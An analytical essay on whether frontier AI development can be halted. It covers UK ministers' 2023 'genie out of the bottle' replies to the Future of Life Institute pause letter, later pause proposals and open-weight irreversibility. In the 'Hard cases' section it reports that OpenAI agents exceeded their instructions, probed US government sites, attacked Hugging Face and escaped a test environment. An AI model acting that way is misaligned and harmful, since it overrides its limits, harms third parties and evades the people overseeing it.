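# Can AI development be halted? The "genie out of the bottle" argument of UK ministers in 2023 and the case for a pause

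## The 2023 call for a pause and the answer of UK ministers

A halt to AI development is a stop to some stated kind of work on artificial intelligence, usually the training of the most capable systems. A pause is a halt that ends on a set date or when a set condition is met. A moratorium is a pause required by a law or an agreement rather than chosen by a developer. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. Three weeks after the letter became public, the UK's security minister, Tom Tugendhat, told a conference in Belfast that there was no stopping AI and that the genie "won't go back in the bottle" (*Security Minister CYBERUK speech*). Other members of the same Conservative government also declined to back a pause or avoided the question, but mostly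 for different reasons.

### How a frontier model is made

The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In spring 2023 the leading one was GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had just released and used in the paid version of its chatbot, ChatGPT.

To make such a model, a company needs data, mostly text, and a very large number of specialised chips. The chips process the data in batches. For each batch, the model predicts the next fragment of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the next prediction more accurate. The parameters are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. After enough rounds of this, the model can write code, pass exams and hold a conversation, although nobody wrote rules for these tasks.

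The whole computation is called a training run and often takes months. Engineers measure the computing power it uses, known as compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Most researchers treat the total as a good proxy for how powerful the model will be, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that the compute used to train the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year.

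Matt Clifford, an investor who helped to prepare Britain's AI summit as the prime minister's representative, described the development of GPT-4 to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said OpenAI finished the model in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million, then spent six months testing it for dangerous capabilities, largely with its own staff, before releasing it to the public. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to require 10 to 100 times that investment, which only a handful of companies could afford, all of them in the United States, London or China. He added that more investment reliably produced more capable models, but that even the developers could not predict which capabilities would emerge.

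Releasing a model is a separate decision from training it. A company can keep the finished model on its own servers and let customers send it questions, or it can publish the parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can copy and run. It can also fine-tune the model first, with a second, much smaller round of training on data from one field, such as biology. The ChatGPT of 2023 did not keep learning from its users between sessions, as Clifford explained when an MP asked. So a company could stop training new models and keep selling the old one, which is what the signatories of the open letter wanted. A regulator could also take a chatbot off the market while its maker trained the next model, as Italy did in the same weeks.

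### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from new technology. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with people including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The letter is dated 22 March and became public on 29 March.

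The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

The signatories also wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, under independent audit, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large pools of compute, settle who is liable for harm and fund safety research. Ordinary work on AI would continue, as they were not calling for "a pause on AI development in general". Two days later, the Future of Life Institute added that the pause would not affect systems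 already on the market and would apply to only "a very small pool of actors". It conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped the pause would get the companies talking and push governments to act.

The signatories relied heavily on the companies' own words. OpenAI had written that at some point the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. "That point is now", the signatories replied. They described an "out-of-control race" towards systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. As precedents they cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics, where they said society had already "hit pause". The Institute's favourite example was the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists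 had stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and at the conference they met government experts, ruled out some experiments and designed rules for the rest.

The Future of Life Institute thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and denied that anybody "wins" by being first to build a system nobody can control. It suspected that the leading laboratories would welcome a pause, and that each kept going because the others did. If so, a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure on each. Critics soon found faults in the letter's design, beginning with the difficulty of telling whether an unfinished model was "more powerful than GPT-4".

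More than 1,100 people had signed when the news broke (Fortune, 2023), and 27,565 had signed by 5 May. The headlines focused on Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the signatories also included the physicist John Hopfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, signed while they were building AI themselves. The British signatories that Ritchie and colleagues highlight include Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, who wrote that year that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". Within months the government had put him in charge of its AI taskforce.

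The letter leaked before its launch, and pranksters or malicious users added the names of people who had never signed. The Institute admitted this on 31 March and said it had since checked the names at the top of the list.

On the day the letter became public, the UK government published a white paper on regulating AI, a policy statement that precedes any legislation. In it, ministers promised to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", a line The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported alongside the letter. They also wrote that specific regulation of models like GPT-4 would be premature. The government had therefore committed itself to light regulation before any minister had to answer the call for a pause.

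Two days later, on 31 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of the data of people in Italy. According to WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023), the regulator's main concerns were that OpenAI was processing personal data unlawfully, that nothing kept children off the service, and that a bug had let some users see the titles of other people's chats. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out the terms for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, add an age gate, let people object to the use of their data, and name a proper legal basis for training on what users typed. Only the last condition concerned training, and it did not limit how powerful a model OpenAI could build. ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April, two days ahead of the deadline,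 according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). The order and the letter had little in common except their timing, though the press often mentioned them together.

### Tugendhat's two speeches

Tugendhat spoke mostly about ransomware, fraud and the police at CYBERUK, the annual conference of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on 20 April 2023. AI was the last of three areas where he wanted government and industry to do more together. He said the chatbots were "not thinking yet", but that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) looked increasingly possible, and that superintelligent computers would transform society more than almost any other advance in history. He could imagine AGI coding weapons. Well before that, he expected AI to make cyber attacks cheap by automating the search for weak points, and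 deepfakes to get better.

Tugendhat then said that, with so much at risk, it was easy to see why some people wanted AI development stopped "altogether". But he argued that the genie would not go back in the bottle "anymore than we can write laws against maths". He supported this with a line he credited to Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs: "technology happens because it is possible".

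Tugendhat then turned to rivals, citing Vladimir Putin's claim that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world" and describing China, with its "vast data sets and fierce determination", as a strong competitor. He added, without explanation, that AI also threatens authoritarian control. He said Britain was one of only a handful of liberal democracies, apart from the United States, that could credibly help to lead AI development, and that staying in front would take investment and cooperation.

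He ended on safety. By the time AGI arrived, people had to be confident that it was under control and "aligned to our values and interests". This is the problem of alignment, making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and he wanted a "national mission" to solve it. That was where the effort belonged, "not in some King Canute like attempt to stop the inevitable". In the popular story Canute, an eleventh-century king of England, orders the tide to halt and gets his feet wet. (In the medieval account he does it on purpose, to show how little a king can command.)

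Tugendhat named neither the letter nor the Institute. He rejected stopping AI development "altogether", which the signatories had explicitly said they were not asking for. Reporters still took him to be answering them. LBC's *‘Genie won’t go back in the bottle’ on AI, says security minister* (2023), a Press Association story, reports him as suggesting that calls to "suspend or stop" development were misguided. A charitable reading is that if Russia and China will build the technology regardless, democracies that pause briefly will lose ground without changing the outcome. The passage about Putin suggests that he had something like this in mind, but he did not make that argument. He also said nothing about six months, the few companies able to train such models, or whether a government could find and stop a very large training run.

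Tugendhat and the signatories held similar views of the danger, and both spoke of confidence. The signatories wrote that nobody should build powerful systems until people were "confident that their effects will be positive". Tugendhat wanted that confidence "by the time we reach the development of AGI". The signatories would therefore have developers wait until the confidence is there, while Tugendhat would have researchers hurry, because AGI is coming on a schedule that nobody sets. He did not say what should happen if they are late, and since he had called AGI's arrival inevitable, he had no obvious answer.

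Tugendhat used the genie image again on 31 October, the eve of the government's AI summit, at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. His speech, *Fraud and AI*, described a chatbot on sale on the dark web that drafts phishing emails, a fake photograph of the Pope in a puffer jacket that had fooled him, and fake audio of a politician that circulated before the Slovak election. "Even if we wanted to, we cannot put the genie back in the bottle", he said, but he immediately added that this was no reason to be passive. He said governments and companies should ask how to build models that resist criminal use, how to use AI to find and remove harmful content, and how to balance growth with security worldwide. He no longer mentioned mathematics, Oppenheimer or Canute. His use of the image was also more modest, since he was now talking about tools that criminals already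 had, whereas in April he had been talking about an AGI that nobody had built.

### What other ministers and officials said

Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, came closest to the Belfast speech when he addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September. "Despite the entreaties we saw from some experts earlier in the year", Dowden (2023) said in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, "I do not believe we can hold back the tide." He saw "no future" in which AI did not develop at an extraordinary pace, because the "starting gun" had gone off in a global race and both companies and countries would push as far and as fast as they could. He also said that the companies' stated aim was to build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence in every way, and that governments would ignore expert warnings of extinction at their citizens' peril. Like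 Tugendhat, Dowden took the danger seriously but thought nobody could halt AI development. He did at least give a mechanism, and competitors could in principle agree to slow a race, which is not true of mathematics.

Paul Scully, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, formally replied to the letter on 17 April, three days before the Belfast speech, after an MP asked whether the government would respond to it. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Scully (2023) noted doubts about some of the signatures and concerns among researchers whose work the letter cited. He pointed out that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". He did not call a pause impossible or unwise, and he described the white paper's plans, including a central team to monitor future risks, as "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter".

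None of these points is much of an answer. The Institute had acknowledged the false signatures more than two weeks earlier, and Bengio's and Russell's were real. The signatories did address laboratories first, but they also told governments explicitly what to do if the laboratories refused. The claim of alignment fits the half of the letter about regulators and audits but leaves out the half about stopping.

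The Foreign Office reused part of this text in its reply to written question HL7071, from the House of Lords, about the government's plans to work through the UN Security Council for a six-month pause on advanced AI. In the reply, as the website Parallel Parliament reproduces it, the Foreign Office repeated that the letter was not aimed at the UK and agreed that a "collaborative approach" with international partners is fundamental. It mentioned no plan for the Security Council and gave no reason against one. Britain did take AI to the Council on 18 July, when the foreign secretary chaired its first briefing on the subject. Six days later, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, described the briefing to the Lords as a call on the world to come together over AI's opportunities and challenges, according to Hansard (2023), the official report of Parliament.

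Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, told the Royal Society on 26 October that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He called this a point of principle, since his government believed in innovation and would always presume in favour of encouraging it. He then asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". This is a much weaker claim than Tugendhat's similar remark about laws and maths, because a law against mathematics would always be absurd, whereas a government can reduce its ignorance about AI, and Sunak was announcing a new institute to do so. He did not mention a pause. He put the risk of losing control of AI completely among the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it.

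Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, took the same view and argued against legislating immediately. "Absolutely, we will eventually have to legislate", she told the Commons on 9 November, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records, but the government had to understand the risks first. She added that a bill would take about a year, while the next set of models would be out within six months. The signatories had concluded from the same mismatch that the models should wait for the rules, but Donelan took the companies' release dates as given and looked for something faster than a law.

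On 30 October, the day before Tugendhat used the genie metaphor for the second time, Donelan said in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe* that AI "is not something that is happening to us" but something that people can and must shape. This seems to conflict with "the inevitable", but one can hold both views, because a technology may be bound to arrive and still take better or worse forms. She did not mention a pause in that speech or in her opening statement to the Commons.

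In June a peer, Lord Harries, asked Camrose whether the International Atomic Energy Agency might be a model for monitoring advanced AI. In his reply, recorded in Hansard (2023), Camrose spoke about including China in international talks but did not address the agency. That autumn he told an interviewer that AGI was "a very serious risk", but he thought it could be solved by getting AI systems to align their goals with human needs, as Fraser reports in *Why Britain’s AI minister isn’t a tech bro*. In PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*, from October 2023, he wanted regulation to follow "measurable, observable evidence" and not the worry that something might happen. He compared AI with genetically modified food, where he thought an "arguably wrong decision" had greatly limited a technology that turned out safer than people feared. That is an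 argument against restricting AI, but it does not support the "genie out of the bottle" argument, because Camrose's complaint is that governments managed to hold genetically modified food back.

Clifford, the official closest to the summit, did not discuss a pause in his evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. He came nearest to Tugendhat's image when he described the dispute over open-weight models. He said opponents of publishing a powerful model call it "irreversible proliferation", because nobody can take the model back once it is published. He was reporting their view, which concerns releasing a finished model, not training a new one.

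### What Britain did instead

The government chose to study frontier models. In the spring of 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and by the summer it had refocused the taskforce on safety, with Hogarth as chair. On 1 and 2 November it held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Bengio, who had signed the letter, agreed to lead an international report on the state of the science. On the second day, in a session without China, nine leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, to do the testing. These measures applied to models that companies had already trained. They did not limit training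 runs and were not binding, and British policy after 2023 had to start from that position. Clifford told the Committee the following week that the companies had signed in good faith but in theory could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

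## What counts as halting AI development

Tugendhat rejected the idea of stopping AI development "altogether". None of the best-known proposals for a halt goes that far, and they differ so much that a good objection to one may not apply to another. Comparing them requires knowing what work each would stop, who would have to stop, how long the stop would last, what would end it and who would enforce it.

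The most important feature of a halt is which work it stops. A halt could cover all AI research, training runs above some size, only work towards superintelligence, or only the release of finished models. It could be unilateral, with one company or country stopping while others continue, or agreed, binding all the leading developers or states at once. If a halt ends when developers meet a condition, somebody has to judge whether they have met it.

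### Five proposals

The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. They hoped safety protocols would be ready by the end of the pause, but did not expressly make resuming training depend on them.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) kept the GPT-4 threshold, but its pause would last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control, rather than for six months. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, the pause would be permanent. The group wants a treaty among all UN member states and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve both large training runs and releases. It defines "more powerful than GPT-4" as having more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as those that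 help to diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt.

PauseAI also wrote in 2024 that individual countries "can and should" act immediately, though it did not expect any of them to continue alone for long. In 2026 the director of its British branch, Joseph Miller, said in PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that "no serious advocate" wanted Britain to shut down its AI industry unilaterally. The two positions are compatible because the group had singled out the United States as the home of nearly all the leading companies, but a minister could easily miss the difference.

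On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The first signatories included the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures, compared with 31,810 for the 2023 letter.

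The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell told Hardin that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Strictly, the proposed halt is a pause, because meeting two conditions would end it. But nobody knows whether or when anyone will meet them, so the halt would work as a ban for a company that wants to build superintelligence now.

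The statement also leaves open who would judge the consensus, who would enforce the prohibition and which work counts as developing superintelligence. Hardin presents it as an alternative to slowing AI development, but that distinction may be hard to maintain, because companies approach superintelligence by training ever more capable general models, and nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce it. An enforceable prohibition would probably need a limit on ordinary frontier training, the subject of the 2023 letter.

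The Institute published a US poll in which 64% said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which seems to count everyone outside the 5% as an opponent. The 64% is the better measure of support for the statement.

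Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took a more cautious position on 4 June 2026. In its paper *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, with little or no human involvement. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark thought this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. People still chose the goals, and Favaro and Clark did not think full recursive self-improvement was inevitable, but they thought it could come before most institutions were ready.

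Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that alignment research and society could catch up. They did not ask anyone to stop yet. Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it promised to work on verification, meaning ways for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they left all three open. The Straits Times still presented the option as a demand in its headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026).

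Three months later Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei is right that this is not a halt, since no kind of work stops. But the difference could become small in practice, because if a company had to wait for its evaluators before starting its next training run, it would be pausing in the meantime.

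| Proposal | What stops | Who must stop | How long | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months | The date | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse |
| PauseAI's agreed pause | Training of general systems above set limits on size, compute or capability | Developers in all UN member states | No fixed term | Assurance of safety and democratic control | An international agency and member states |
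| The 2025 superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, by implication | No fixed term | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| Anthropic's option to slow or pause | Frontier development, in whole or part | Developers near the frontier, in several countries | Temporary | Not stated | Not stated, but each developer must be able to check the others |
| Amodei's pacing | Nothing; capabilities grow more slowly | Frontier companies, and later states | No fixed term | Not stated | Outside evaluators, with government support |

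### Hard cases

A company sometimes stops its own training after an accident. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites that summer. Within hours it announced a pause in training its latest models (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It had done the same in July, after its agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI then tightened its test security, but its agents escaped from a secure test environment again the weekend before the second pause (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026).

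OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October after 11 days, which would put the start of the pause several days before OpenAI announced it. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company said on 23 October that it had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access for the models.

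This was a halt, specifically a unilateral pause. It covered a stated kind of work and had a condition for ending, although OpenAI set that condition, judged whether it had met it and enforced the pause on itself. Manheim had argued in *What's in a Pause?* (2023) that a halt by a single company is not credible without assurances, and that a voluntary pause might hide continued work followed by a slightly later release. Eleven days is also short compared with a training run of several months. Still, a leading developer stopped training its most advanced models for a safety reason, with rivals close behind, and then started again.

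The other hard case is a state that blocks a service but not its development, as Italy did with ChatGPT. China requires approval before a company can release a chatbot, and Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, took this as proof that governments can slow releases if they want to, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that gives the government 30 days to review the most powerful models before release, The Straits Times reported.

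These measures can halt a release but not development, because the company can keep training. The same is true of the testing agreed at Bletchley. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pauses, gives limits on deploying large language models without limits on training them as an example of "totally mis-aimed regulation". That is a little harsh, since a company that cannot sell a model has less money to train the next one. But the OpenAI agents that escaped in September 2026 were in a test environment, where a rule about release would not have applied.

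### Why critics called the six-month pause impractical

Many critics of the 2023 letter started with enforcement. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because only government intervention could enforce it (quoted in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, 2023). After a public conversation with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, Ng wrote in *Time to push back on AI pessimism* (2023) that a pause was unworkable unless governments intervened, which would do even more harm to competition and innovation. In arguing that governments should not stop the companies, Ng assumes that they could.

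The signatories named governments as the fallback but did not say which government would act, under what law or with what inspectors. Manheim favoured an international moratorium but thought nobody could monitor an immediate pause, "much less enforce" it. He wanted countries to start by requiring developers to register large models, and to pass laws that would, from 2025, ban unreviewed systems larger than GPT-4.

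It was also unclear which models the laboratories were supposed to stop training. A developer learns how capable a model is mostly after training it, so a rule that applies before training has to use a measure other than capability. The Future of Life Institute suggested training compute, writing that a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". It gave no number, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so a rival could not have known whether the pause covered its next model.

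PauseAI's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP fixes this for a while, but it becomes less useful as algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) therefore includes an article stating that the thresholds will need to come down over time. A fixed number also invites evasion. Nora Belrose, an opponent of a pause, expected developers to build models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently.

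Belrose was writing for an online debate that Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted in September 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that every participant thought AI was dangerous and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find one who would defend a plain six-month pause. He wrote that most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, the companies could have kept to the pause without changing their plans.

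Alexander also wrote that chips would keep improving during the six months, so the companies might all jump ahead at once afterward instead of advancing gradually. Unused hardware or ideas that build up during a pause and could cause such a jump are called an overhang.

Some participants wanted to time a pause more carefully. In what Alexander called a surgical pause, the leading developers would wait until just before AI became dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than their lead over rivals. Alignment researchers would then have the most advanced models to study. But nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is. In a regulatory pause, developers would stop training until governments had set up an agency to license it.

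A pause that ends when a condition is met, rather than on a set date, may last too long. According to Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, moratoriums on technology seem either to end quickly, like those on recombinant DNA in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014, or to become indefinite bans. If so, the people who start a pause cannot count on controlling its length.

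Critics also questioned how a pause would be used. Amodei still thinks one made "little sense" in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He wrote that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two would be very valuable. His objection to a 2023 pause is fair if the pause was meant for alignment research, though he was running a competing laboratory at the time and had a stake in whether development paused. The objection does not apply to the signatories' plans for regulators, audits and liability rules, which could be developed without more capable models.

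### The complaint that the letter asked too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than 20 years, refused to sign for the opposite reason. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the signatories were "asking for too little". He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions. AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

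He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track every specialised chip sold and cap the compute anyone could use for training, then lower the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, which Yudkowsky denied two days later. He made the only proposal from that spring that fully specifies who would enforce the halt and how, and it shows how dangerous an unconditional halt might be. He did not expect any government to adopt it.

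The Future of Life Institute did not answer Yudkowsky directly in its published replies. It acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent". It cited UNESCO's use of the letter to press member states on AI ethics as a sign that the letter was already influencing governments. The Institute told those who thought the danger was hype that it might be wrong about how soon general AI would arrive, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. Alexander explained the letter's modest request as a compromise that people signed to show support for one or another of the stronger positions behind it.

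No laboratory paused, and six months after the letter, work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", as Axios put it, although the public had become more worried and regulators were hurrying to finish their rules. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, accused the organisers of "virtue signaling" and thought they had lost credibility with the people they needed to persuade. Aguirre dismissed the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from companies as "not nearly up to the task". He now hoped the coming British summit would help slow AI, but the British government did not intend to limit training.

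### Three senses of "cannot be halted"

Something is physically unstoppable if no human action would stop it, like the tide in the story of Canute. Training frontier models can be stopped because it depends on machines that people can switch off, and OpenAI halted its own training twice in 2026. What people have already learned or published comes closer to being unstoppable, because nobody can make the world forget a method or recall every copy of an open-weight model. People who compare AI development to a genie or to mathematics are claiming that a halt is physically impossible.

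A halt is administratively impossible if nobody has the means to define the forbidden work, detect it and make people stop. The premise that nobody could enforce a halt is a claim of this kind. Manheim thought a halt was impossible in this sense in 2023, because he found no clear criteria and no reasonable way to monitor an agreement. He also listed steps governments could take to change this, so a halt that is administratively impossible one year may be possible a few years later.

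The claim that AI development cannot be halted may be political, meaning that the people who could stop it will not choose to. After OpenAI's second pause, Condon reported, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. He was describing a decision, which he or a successor could reverse. The premise that rivals would not stop is also political. So is the line Tugendhat credited to Oppenheimer, that technology happens because it is possible, since somebody still has to decide to build it. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction when he defended his own proposal in TIME, writing that "there's extraordinary, and then there's impossible". Tugendhat's comparison with mathematics implies that a halt is impossible, but his remarks about Putin and China could show at most that it would be extraordinary.

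## What cannot be undone: the genie comparison

Tugendhat made his case in a few sentences and left some of its premises unstated. With the gaps filled in, partly from what other ministers said, the argument has six premises:

1. AI cannot be undone. Tugendhat stated this with the image of the genie.
2. The law cannot forbid ideas. He stated this too, by comparing a halt to laws against maths.
3. What is possible gets built. This is the line he credited to Oppenheimer.
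4. Nobody could enforce a halt. Tugendhat did not mention enforcement, so anyone defending him has to supply this premise.
5. Rivals would continue. He named Russia and China as competitors but did not say what they would do during a halt. Dowden came closer when he described a global race.
6. A country that stops alone loses security and influence. Tugendhat only hinted at this, when he spoke of keeping Britain "in the front rank of AI powers".

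He concluded, explicitly, that effort should go into alignment and not into stopping.

Tugendhat makes two arguments, one that a halt is impossible and one that it would fail or backfire, and either could be right without the other. If AI cannot be undone, ideas cannot be forbidden and everything possible gets built, then a halt is impossible, and the second argument's points about enforcement, rivals such as China and the disadvantages of stopping alone are irrelevant. His conclusion also assumes that stopping and alignment compete for the same effort. The signatories of the 2023 letter thought the opposite, since they wanted developers to use the pause to work on safety.

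### What is already public

Much of AI development cannot be undone. By April 2023, researchers had published the main methods behind large language models, many engineers knew how to use them, and ChatGPT had shown the public that the methods worked.

Some of the models were public as well. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters. Within days a full copy was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could get it. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that LLaMA would now "always be available to bad actors". They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and took down shortly after release because it gave false and troubling answers. Nobody could withdraw the LLaMA files in the same way. The *International AI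 Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the report that Bengio agreed to lead after Bletchley, treats the release of any open-weight model as irreversible for this reason.

A government can, by contrast, have a closed model withdrawn even after millions of people have used it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company said it would have to disable both models for every customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

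GPT-4 was a closed model too. OpenAI kept the parameters private, so it could have withdrawn or even deleted the model. But people would still have known that such a model works and roughly how to build one.

The British government's own experts make the same distinction. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, writes that the developer of a closed model can still detect misuse, improve safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model after release, but that with open weights "these options are lost permanently".

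Even then, someone with a copy may not be able to use it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models need so much compute and expertise that, for now, mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. This protection is temporary, because smaller models catch up. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

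### Why a successor does not have to follow

Suppose, then, that nobody can remove LLaMA from the internet or the methods behind GPT-4 from people's heads. It does not follow that anybody has to train GPT-5. "AI" can mean the models that exist or the work of making new ones, and Tugendhat's image supports a claim about the first while he needed a claim about the second. A genie leaves its bottle once. Frontier models arrive one at a time, and for each of them a company has to find the money, secure the chips and run them for months. It can decide not to. (In the *Arabian Nights* the fisherman does get the jinni back into the jar, by doubting aloud that he could ever have fitted.)

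Most pause advocates do not dispute that existing AI is here to stay. The 2023 letter did not cover existing systems, and PauseAI would keep almost all of them legal. To answer these advocates, Tugendhat would have to show that existing AI makes the next models unavoidable.

The best attempt at this appeals to falling costs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model each year. The access effect is that a model of fixed quality becomes cheaper to train each year, so more developers can afford it. In the paper's example, a large investor, a smaller one and an individual all start out unable to afford some capability. The large investor gets it first. Eventually even the individual can train a model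 that has it, but by then the larger investors have something much better.

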